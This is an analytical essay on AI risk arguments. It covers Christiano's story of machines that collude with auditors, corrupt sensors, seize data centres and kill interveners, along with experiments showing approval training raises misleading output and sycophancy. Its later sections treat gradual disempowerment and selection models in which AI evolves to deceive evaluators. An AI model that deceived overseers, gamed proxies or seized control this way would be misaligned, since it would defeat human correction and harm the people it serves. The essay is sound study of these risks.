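In the story, AI systems run factories, choose investments and design weapons. People can no longer follow the systems' reasoning, so they judge them by results. Some early failures are embarrassing. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report that its revenue doesn't support. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the enemy has corrupted the city's communications to make everything look fine.

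Each of these problems is easy to fix. People penalise any fraud that comes to light later, add satellites and cameras, and audit the auditors. The AI systems learn to treat early indicators as clues and to make sure nothing looks suspicious next year either. When criminals start using drones to rob and kidnap people, new regulations stop the attacks by making them traceable. People become healthier, happier and better educated by every measure they have.

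Meanwhile, machines now build most of the sensors, and other machines check them. People also train watchdog systems to warn them of danger. But a system trained to find frightening stories can always find one, and people can't tell real warnings from false ones. Eventually the machines break into the sensors, seize the data centres and permanently replace the records with good news. They stop or kill any humans who try to intervene.

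Competition matters less here than in the Production Web. The harm comes from people's inability to judge what the machines are doing, and competition explains why people don't shut the machines down. For a while they still could, but a country that shut everything down alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can show it convincing forecasts of this.

A reader asked why no security AI would earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that if people could understand the evidence, they would train systems to show it to them. The plot therefore has to be one that people can't recognise as bad even after someone has pointed out every risk. He accepted that this was more pessimistic than he usually expects. He had also introduced the story as an unlikely combination in which alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected,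 each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his views.

The ending also makes the 2021 story closer to a takeover scenario than the 2019 one. Once a system is capable enough, the surest way to keep a reading high is to control the meter, which requires controlling the people who might reset it. The machines therefore take power, though only as a means of keeping their readings high.

### Models trained to win over an audience

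El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* experiments test the first part of this argument, that optimising for a proxy makes it diverge from what people wanted. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real electronics products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who picked a winner from each pair of messages.

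El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. One was to imitate the winning messages. The other, "text feedback", also trained them to predict the audience's comments. Afterwards GPT-4o compared new messages with the original material and flagged misleading ones. With text feedback, the results were:

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
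|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, so it doesn't translate directly into sales or votes. The headline figures also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales came from training Llama on winning messages alone, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation came from the run that used text feedback.

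Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. Llama's sales training added about three misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's social media result is much more worrying because its disinformation almost tripled, but Llama became more popular on the same task while its disinformation fell. Some of the errors also look more like accidental mistakes than attempts to gain an audience. For example, one trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which probably wouldn't attract many more readers.

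El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. The models still learned to win. On average, misleading sales pitches rose by 18%, but election disinformation didn't change. Overall, training for approval seems to make models somewhat less honest in many settings, though how much depends heavily on the model and the audience.

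Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions too, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. But they judged only the descriptions. In another example, a trained model made up the claim that a watch case was silicone, and a buyer who received something else might well return it. A seller who counted returns as well as sales would catch this, just as people in Christiano's story catch the Ponzi scheme.

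*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that AI agents used strategic deception in simulated negotiations, and warns that agents could do the same when companies train them to maximise financial returns.

Companies already optimise for engagement on real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The team also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but ended up using these predictions only to select training examples. It relied mainly on trained annotators for the reward, because user data stayed noisy even after heavy filtering and the team could control the quality of annotators' judgements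 much more closely.

In this real case, people noticed that one proxy was unreliable and relied on a better one. But the overall target was still engagement, and a longer conversation isn't necessarily good for the person having it.

### Does approval training cause flattery?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, looks like an everyday example of Christiano's argument. Users reward agreement, so models learn to agree. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for people's well-being, describes sycophancy as a predictable result of rewarding affirmation and cites OpenAI's rollback of updates that had made its models too flattering.

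Recent evidence complicates this explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training, using three measures. The models had picked up most of their sycophancy before preference training, from general text and curated examples of good answers. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Developers may have chosen some of the curated examples because people liked them, so approval could still contribute indirectly.

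*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. The more agreeable answer won 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one won 19.8% of the time. In the remaining cases, the two were equally agreeable. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap grew to 23.4 points. But in a dataset built to capture the values of people in five countries, less agreeable answers to such claims won slightly more often. People don't always reward flattery, and how developers ask for their preferences makes a large difference.

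The same researchers replaced human judges with an AI judge that scored answers for values such as empathy and supportiveness. They deliberately picked values likely to favour sycophancy. Models trained on these scores agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on scores that gave those values less emphasis. Placing a matching user profile just before the question had a larger effect, about 7 points across 14 models, without any extra training.

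*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users also stated a belief of their own. People do want warmth, but training for it reduced accuracy, which they also want.

These experiments support the claim that proxies diverge from what people want, though often by modest amounts. They don't test the claim that people will lose the ability to notice the divergence. Researchers found it in every case, usually with another AI model as the judge. El and Zou checked their judge against human labels on 100 examples and found good agreement on four of its five tests. Christiano's scenario requires checks like these to fail in ways that nobody can detect.

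### Has the argument dropped goal misspecification?

On one reading, this scenario is only goal misspecification spread across millions of systems. The financial adviser in Christiano's 2021 story knows that its client will be furious about the Ponzi scheme but goes ahead anyway, because it is pursuing an account balance that looks good, while the client wanted real savings. Christiano takes this view. When Critch asked which machines in the story were misaligned, Christiano answered that they all were.

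If that is right, technical alignment work could prevent the catastrophe. The main task would be training AI systems to accurately report the information they have, even when nobody can check the answer. A good method would spread quickly, because no client wants an adviser that cheats them. But partial success could be dangerous, because patches that remove the visible failures without changing what the systems optimise for would also remove the warnings that might have led people to act.

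On the other reading, the institution has the wrong goal. Suppose a police chief's budget depends on reported crime, and the chief asks an AI to bring the reports down. The AI discourages people from reporting crimes, so reports fall as the chief wanted, but the public is no safer. The AI is intent-aligned because it does what its operator wants. Better alignment would only give the chief a more effective tool. Changing what the budget depends on would help more, as would an independent survey of how often people are victims of crime. Honest AI could still be useful, but mainly to citizens who want to find out what the police are doing.

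The two readings differ on what would happen if the AI explained everything plainly to its operator. The investor would take the money out of the Ponzi scheme, but the police chief may already know what the AI would explain. El and Zou's sellers could be in either position, since their models were told to be truthful but rewarded for winning. A company that learned about the invented silicone might correct the pitch, or it might look at the sales figures and leave the pitch alone.

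Christiano's two stories fit the first reading better, because most of the people in them are victims of their own systems and would change course if they understood what was happening. The argument works without goal misspecification only where operators would keep pursuing the target even after learning what was happening, and where competition or weak accountability lets them stay in charge. Some institutions today meet these conditions, but Christiano doesn't show that enough of them do for humanity to lose control of its future.

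## Why might institutions stop serving people once AI does the work?

A police chief who pursues the wrong target still needs officers who will follow orders, and the city that pays them needs taxpayers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that needs like these do much to keep institutions on people's side. If AI did the work, institutions could pursue bad targets much further than they can today. *Gradual disempowerment* is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The argument has six premises:

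1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose and partly because they can't run without people.
3. Both of these weaken as AI takes over the work.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. When one system stops serving people, it makes the others worse.
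6. If they all drift together, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

No AI system has to disobey anyone or plan to take power.

The second premise matters most. Suppose a government wants to save money by letting its schools decay. Parents can vote it out. This is a form of *explicit control*, as are strikes and boycotts. But even a dictator has a reason to keep the schools open, because the country needs engineers and soldiers who can read a manual. This is *implicit alignment*, the tendency of institutions to serve people because they depend on people's work, money, belief or consent. Explicit control often relies on this dependence too, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers.

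It is hard to say how much implicit alignment contributes, because no society has ever done without it. The first premise is also debatable. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion but thinks institutions often serve people terribly even now, and get away with it because modern technology produces such a large surplus. His objection does little to weaken the argument, which only requires institutions to get worse.

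### The economy

Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all expect to be paid, and none of them has to care about the customer. The customer has money to spend mainly because someone pays for his or her work too. Most of the economy works this way. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century.

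Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, it is much less clear what the worker should do instead. Wages would then stop being the main way people get money, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Firms have reasons to switch to AI even if they would prefer not to. As in the Production Web, close human oversight makes them slower than their rivals. They can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also brings taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for software. Firms and students may also stop investing in a skill long before AI masters it, because they expect that it will. People with the skill then become scarce, which makes AI the obvious replacement.

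Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich or get richer but have less and less say in what the economy does. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. To detect either early, they suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money it spends unsupervised.

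### What the job figures can show

Job figures are easier to find but hard to interpret. Counts of layoffs due to AI rely on companies' own explanations, and blaming AI may sound better than admitting to weak sales. These counts also leave out people who were never hired, though hiring is where the effect should appear first if firms stop investing in human skills ahead of automation. Hiring figures would show that effect, but hiring also falls for other reasons, such as higher interest rates.

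Even perfect job figures would not measure influence. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends still has a job, and a survey of AI use at work would count her as a user whether she overrules the software every day or never. An accountant who loses his job still has a vote and perhaps some shares. Employment could also look healthy until quite late. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. A strong labour market therefore wouldn't refute their argument, which makes the argument hard to test. It would be more useful to know how often organisations overrule their AI systems and how much they lose by doing so.

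### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" broadly, to cover beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They treat these as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. A good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes spreads partly because the people who adopt it do well. Harmful ideas spread too, but an idea that kills its followers, such as a sect's instruction to starve, soon has few people left to spread it.

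AI could remove that limit, because AI systems could create, refine and pass on an idea even if no human benefited from it. This is one of the stronger parts of the argument. Even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which rejects much of the rest, calls it a great point.

An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, including Llama 3.1 405B, would then adopt a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues see this as a cultural pattern that spreads because machines can easily reproduce it. However, people initially spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so it is only weak evidence that cultural patterns can spread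 without human involvement.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will keep control of culture as its consumers. If some people let AI-made entertainment ruin their lives, it argues, others will notice and copy those who are flourishing. Kulveit replied that culture also shapes what consumers want. As an example, he cited anonymous accounts that he thinks influence Elon Musk's opinions, though the people in India and Pakistan who run them have almost no economic power.

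Another commenter made a good case for optimism. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because the few writers on its side were less witty. AI would make it easy for everyone to produce witty writing. If there is a limit to how engaging content can be, groups that favour human control might match their opponents with 1% of the resources, and people could choose the message they liked better. This argument holds only if people can still find both messages, so it would help to know who controls recommendation systems, as well as how much content AI produces.

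### A state that lives on AI taxes

States need people to pay taxes, fight, keep order and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has historically encouraged states to educate their citizens and extend political rights. David Duvenaud, a co-author, said "Life can only get so bad when you're needed" in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

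In a hypothetical country, people at first produce 90 of the 100 units of output and AI produces 10. Later the economy grows tenfold, but people produce only 50 units and AI produces 950. The government taxes all output at 30%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | 30 | 300 |
| Revenue lost if people produce a fifth less | 5.4 (18%) | 3 (1%) |
| Revenue lost if AI produces a fifth less | 0.6 (2%) | 57 (19%) |

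Before AI takes over the work, a government that neglects schools or provokes a long general strike could lose nearly a fifth of its income. Afterwards, doing either would hardly affect its income. It would have a strong reason to listen to the AI companies, though, because it would lose substantial income if they carried out a threat to move a fifth of their production abroad.

The state could also support its people much more easily than before. With a third of its revenue, it could give each person more than three times what its entire revenue would have provided before. But it would no longer lose money if it chose not to support them.

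The closest real cases are *rentier states*, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. But oil income doesn't always end democracy. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Some Gulf monarchies give citizens little say but treat them generously, which looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment. The comparison may also understate the risk, because every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and a state run by AI might not.

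Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He alludes to Mitt Romney's remark about the 47% of Americans who pay no income tax, who can still vote. He puts more weight on people's ability to refuse to work or to rebel, which AI also threatens. Police officers and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats its own troops' families risks a coup. An automated force would remove both risks to the government, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it began.

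Duvenaud adds that mass unemployment could provoke repression. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing to do all day, many might spend the time campaigning for a larger share of AI's output. He thinks a state would collapse if it allowed today's forms of disruption on that scale, so governments would restrict them. Governments would no longer have to worry that the restrictions would keep people from getting to work.

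Warning signs would include a falling share of revenue from people's work and spending, laws too complex for people to follow without AI, and elections that change the government but not its policies. The last sign is hard to interpret because voters have long complained about it.

### Why one system might not repair another

State regulation of the economy and cultural pressure on the state could help keep institutions serving people, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also do harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies have a similar reason to lobby against rules that would limit how many workers they replace.

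Reasonable policies that fix a problem in one system can also make people more dependent on another system that is under pressure. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI to give everyone an income. This solves the economic problem, but people who used to fund the state now live on its payments, and the state no longer relies on them. If the state also regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they hear about the state.

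The loss could be irreversible because people would need money, votes that count, a shared understanding of the problem, or the ability to stop work to reverse it, and they would be losing all of these. Any attempt at regulation also faces the problem that a country that held back alone could fall behind others.

The connections could equally help keep institutions serving people. People start with most of the money, the votes and the guns, and can use each to protect the others. Kulveit and colleagues answer that there is pressure to replace people with AI in all three systems at once, so none of them can be relied on to keep serving people. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the harm would spread faster than people could repair it. Kulveit and colleagues also leave for future research the question of which tipping points would critically compromise human influence, so the claim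 that the loss would be permanent remains a conjecture.

### Will people still own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still collect the profits if AI systems did all the work. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition between AI workers that anyone can copy may push those wages down to the cost of running them. If wages stay above that cost, governments can tax more than half of those wages and give the money to people. The critic expects wealth to end up with a very small number of people.

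Kulveit replied that it is hard to keep a stake in an economy while technology is transforming it, and that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. Ownership can also become a formality. The British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what it collects or how to spend it. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the new wealth.

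These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. By Duvenaud's own account, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, and the new wealth went to other people. A commenter on the critique also pointed out that Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, which is closer to a takeover than to a gradual loss of power.

Humanity as a whole would lose its wealth only if AI-run organisations kept the profits for themselves. The critic sees no competitive reason for that, since an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still receive the income. Mowshowitz thinks many people will deliberately make their AI systems independent, because the most effective way to achieve a goal will be to give an AI the resources and let it act on its own. But this only explains why owners would give up control of decisions, not why they would give up the profits. In an online discussion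 of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he had no objection to handing decisions to AI, and that what mattered was "who ultimately gets to spend the profits".

Ownership is probably a good defence for people who own a lot, as long as the state keeps enforcing their claims. People who own little would depend on redistribution, and therefore on the kind of state described above. The critic suggests that governments could use AI taxes to give everyone a sum they must invest, and let them spend only the returns. People would have an income without a new payment from the state every year. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could still confiscate the accounts.

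### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

Like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks people with aligned AI can ask it where things are heading and change course if they are going to lose power. This doesn't require people to cooperate with each other, because powerful people want to stay powerful.

One of the paper's authors called this a good objection, which the paper had not directly addressed, and replied that it depends on how much people must give up to avoid the trap. If cooperation requires large sacrifices, they could enter the trap knowingly. Another argued that stopping for advice would be too slow, because if AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits days for humans to discuss the matter will lose. Greenblatt answered that he had never suggested people should approve every decision, only that they would ask for advice at some point. This seems right, since a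 shareholder can let an AI run the company all year and still ask once whether she is about to lose control of it.

A better reply is that many AI systems will work for institutions. Kulveit thinks that the person officially in charge of a state or large company often serves the institution more than they direct it. If a government's AI is loyal to the institution, the government's leaders may end up approving whatever the AI proposes. If the AI is loyal to the president personally, the result could be a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist. In one author's example, rival factions keep editing the instructions of a government's AI until it is devoted to the growth of one part of the government, and everyone else is permanently marginalised. Greenblatt agreed that a badly chosen target like this could cause an existential catastrophe.

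People may also not want good advice. A commenter in the same discussion proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies people's preferences can't make them wiser than they want to be. Some people would rather keep a cherished belief than hear that it is wrong. If half of all leaders let their advisers negotiate a treaty to keep AI under human oversight but the other half refused, the race would continue.

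The critic developed this idea into probably the best version of the argument for a world with aligned AI. In this scenario, companies find that flattering systems sell better than truthful ones, governments prefer systems that justify their policies, and eventually hardly anyone hears warnings about disempowerment. The critic found this more convincing than expected but still not very likely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. Companies could also keep truthful models for their own use. A few well-informed people at the top would be enough to prevent the disempowerment of all humans, but they might not protect everyone else.

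### Would voters and governments resist?

80,000 Hours' introductory profile *Gradual disempowerment* describes how resistance might fail. The first companies and politicians to use AI do very well, so their competitors copy them. Later, a board overrules its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they no longer understand the systems running public services well enough to change them. By the time the systems are clearly drifting away from what people need, it is hard to go back.

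Duvenaud expects politicians to promise that AI will never take anyone's job, and voters to support them, but without a workable policy for keeping that promise. He points out that no one held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. When a government believes its survival depends on keeping up with its rivals, it may not leave the choice to voters.

A slow catastrophe also gives people more chances to learn. The critic thinks it may make sense to leave much of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help. Negotiations may also involve only a few parties, perhaps the United States, China and a handful of companies. Another sceptic asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. He asked for a simple story in which each step is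 plausible and AI, rather than shareholders or dictators, ends up in control.

The argument that institutions might stop serving people once AI does the work lacks a full explanation of why they would. It is more convincing for losses that voters hardly notice or can't agree on, such as the declining influence of elections, than for starvation. The danger is that unnoticed losses leave people unable to resist when the obvious ones begin.

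Mowshowitz quotes a different view from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked when humans were ever in control and expected checks and balances between AI systems to last, since systems in China and America are unlikely to collude. Mowshowitz replied that the argument Cowen was disputing doesn't involve collusion. Rivalry between AI systems might do little to protect people who have nothing to offer either side, just as rivalry between humans has never done much to protect monkeys.

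### Does a smaller share make anyone worse off?

Suppose a family's wealth grows by 10% a year while the economy grows by 30%. After ten years the family is 2.6 times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by about four fifths. Most people would be happy with that. Critics argue that relative disempowerment might be no worse for humanity as a whole. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that if AI is well aligned and makes better decisions than people do, it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control.

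Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. Kulveit and colleagues would consider a similar outcome for humanity an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct resources towards the future they wanted. Whether that outcome is a catastrophe depends on one's values. 80,000 Hours includes the view that it wouldn't be a catastrophe in its list of reasons to give the problem lower priority. It also says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

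The claim that a small share of output would leave people deprived is harder to defend. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1% of the world's GDP today. Another commenter replied that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would cost closer to 100%. But if the economy became a thousand times larger and prices stayed the same, that level of comfort would cost only 0.1% of output.

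Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period in which goods and services become very cheap, but prices might not stay low. The danger comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that something basic, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce again. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land, while others come to see this as criminally decadent because the same acre could support millions of digital minds.

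The family would be safe as long as the law protected its property, however valuable the land became. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small rent forever. He worries that they would then depend entirely on the goodwill of a government and an economy that had no use for them.

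## Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system kept doing what its operator asked. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would also change the systems themselves. He claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps something propagate itself at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. Biologists and philosophers dispute how far that tendency extends to AI. The tendency matters only if selection shapes AI at all, and Hendrycks thinks selection may become the dominant force in AI development, ahead of developers' intentions.

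### Three conditions for natural selection

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes or living things. Selection happens wherever individuals differ (*variation*), later individuals resemble earlier ones (*retention*), and some variants spread faster than others (*differential fitness*).

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of how a design can spread among things that don't reproduce. Internet Explorer was slow and often failed to display pages properly, so people switched to Chrome. Microsoft eventually replaced Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

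He argues that AI systems meet each condition. They vary because users want different things. One company might tell its AI agent not to break the law, while a less scrupulous company might tell its agent not to get caught breaking it. Retention occurs because developers fine-tune earlier models, imitate rivals and reuse datasets and designs that worked. Even a model trained from scratch inherits a lot from its predecessors.

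An AI system's *fitness* is the rate at which people or machines copy, imitate or deploy it, relative to other variants. Accurate and cheap systems gain customers and imitators. A system might also gain them if it only seems useful, or if it is so entangled in a company's work that nobody dares to switch it off.

It is hard to disagree with any of this. But the same three conditions hold for breakfast cereals, so meeting them can't be enough to cause alarm. Hendrycks needs the stronger claim that selection will outweigh deliberate design, and he gives several reasons for it:

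- Developers can modify software hundreds of times an hour, so millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.
- As in the Production Web, companies remove checks that slow them down.
- Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the abilities of modern neural networks often surprise the people who train them.
- If AI systems design their own successors, the original designers' intentions will matter less with each generation.

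Hendrycks contrasts this with a story about OpenMind, a fictional lab that discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that hardly anyone competes. The lab's trustworthy researchers then shape nearly all the AI in the world. He considers this scenario highly improbable, but it shows that his argument depends on rivalry, since a monopoly or a worldwide agreement could keep selection weak.

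### The Price equation

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price developed in the early 1970s, gives the change in a population's average trait from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form equivalent to this:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f* / *f̄*, *z*) + E(*z′* − *z*)

Here *z* is a variant's value for some trait, *z̄* is the population average and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average over one round. A variant's fitness, *f*, is the number of copies it has in the next round for each copy it has now, and *f̄* is the average fitness. The covariance, Cov, is positive if variants with more of the trait spread faster and negative if they spread more slowly. The average value of the trait among a variant's successors is *z′*, so *z′* − *z* is any change that developers make between one version and the next. E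 is the average of this change across variants, with more weight given to those that leave more successors.

Suppose three AI sales agents differ in how strictly they follow rules, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each starts with 100 copies in use.

| Variant | Strictness (*z*) | Copies now | Adoption rate (*f*) | Copies next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Moderate | 6 | 100 | 1.2 | 120 |
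| Lax | 3 | 100 | 1.4 | 140 |

Average strictness starts at 6 and average fitness is 1.2. The covariance of *f* and *z* is the average of their products minus the product of their averages, or 6.8 − 7.2 = −0.4. Dividing by 1.2 gives −0.33, so average strictness falls to 5.67 in one round. No agent became less strict, and the strict one lost no customers. After ten rounds at the same rates, the average would be about 3.7.

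If customers preferred strict agents instead and the adoption rates were reversed, average strictness would rise by 0.33. If customers still preferred lax agents, developers could raise the average by making every new copy half a point stricter than its predecessor. The second term would then add 0.5, and the average would rise to 6.17.

The equation therefore describes change in any population, but it can't be used to predict whether strict or lax systems will spread. Hendrycks's conclusion holds only if the covariance stays negative and people fail to compensate for it.

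### Evolution in a simulated market

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created a population that meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Twenty AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did arithmetic with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded version of a top-five earner's.

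One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for wrong answers but charged one unit for every token (a fragment of text) that an agent wrote. An agent that used 309 tokens per round, the average at the start, lost a net 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth.

After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen from 37% to 94% in the first market. In the second, it had fallen from 37% to 10%, and token use had dropped by about half. The payment rule didn't reward wrong answers, but agents that wrote less also did less reasoning, so selection for short answers reduced accuracy too. In eight of the second market's ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

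The agents had no memory, no feedback and no information about how the market paid them, so none of them could have been scheming. When the researchers removed agents at random in a third population, accuracy rose to 67%, though this change wasn't statistically significant. Rewording the prompts therefore doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy.

This is good evidence that selection can give AI systems a harmful trait that nobody wanted and no agent was pursuing. It is weaker evidence about real markets, because the researchers did all the copying and removing themselves, and few customers would keep paying for a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten. The result is more worrying for traits that customers can't easily check.

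### Are AI systems more like dogs than wolves?

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that these are only the minimum for natural selection. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals are copied, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

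Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is a marginal case of natural selection. Engineers often redesign systems in large leaps, while biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes. Developers also borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, people who can think ahead choose which changes to try and which systems to keep.

They say Hendrycks uses Lewontin's broad definition to show that selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Dogs also meet the broad definition, because they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have. But people often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so many breeds became gentle and obedient. AI companies similarly decide which systems to release, and they have good reasons to prefer useful and docile ones.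 GPT-5, for example, didn't come from GPT-4 copying itself and competing in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich don't think that domestication guarantees safety. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethality. They also don't think breeders need to understand what they are breeding. Farmers bred tame animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although their crops occasionally turned poisonous.

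They also doubt that market competition turns breeding into blind selection. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. The security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. However, plane crashes are widely reported, while a business using an AI sales agent may never find out that the agent misled someone, and may even profit from the deception.

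*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a related reason to worry less. Living things have a drive to maintain themselves because lineages without one died out. A language model produces text for other people and takes its goals from their prompts, so Heylighen thinks it has no motive to survive or dominate. This may be true of current models, but Hendrycks's argument doesn't require such a motive. Pilgrim's agents had no reason to care about going bankrupt, yet the ones that wrote least took over the market.

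### How breeders can lose control

Domestication protects people only if they can select for what they want. Buyers can judge only whether an AI system appears useful, which may differ from whether it is. In Harris's model, AI programs design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program gets. If programs can get extra computing power by fooling their evaluators, on top of what they get for real ability, evolution favours both ability and deception, even though people control the rewards throughout. This result holds if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some chance of leaving successors just like itself. Harris suggests basing the rewards on objective tests instead of human judgement.

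Goodhart's law also applies to self-improving systems. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate several variants of themselves and keep whichever one an evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator has the wrong target, generating more variants leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. Natural selection can eventually correct the error because it acts on real results, but it may be slow. This offers limited reassurance, because the "right" behaviour in the model is whatever makes the population grow fastest. Inaccurate evaluation is also a weak point in a related model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), where selection favours no alignment at all if people are too inaccurate at directing support to aligned systems.

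Control over the breeding of AI systems is also spread among many parties. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise this problem in a 2026 paper, which Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes and answers. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are free to download. Its developer may have selected for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement, and a criminal for skill at hacking.

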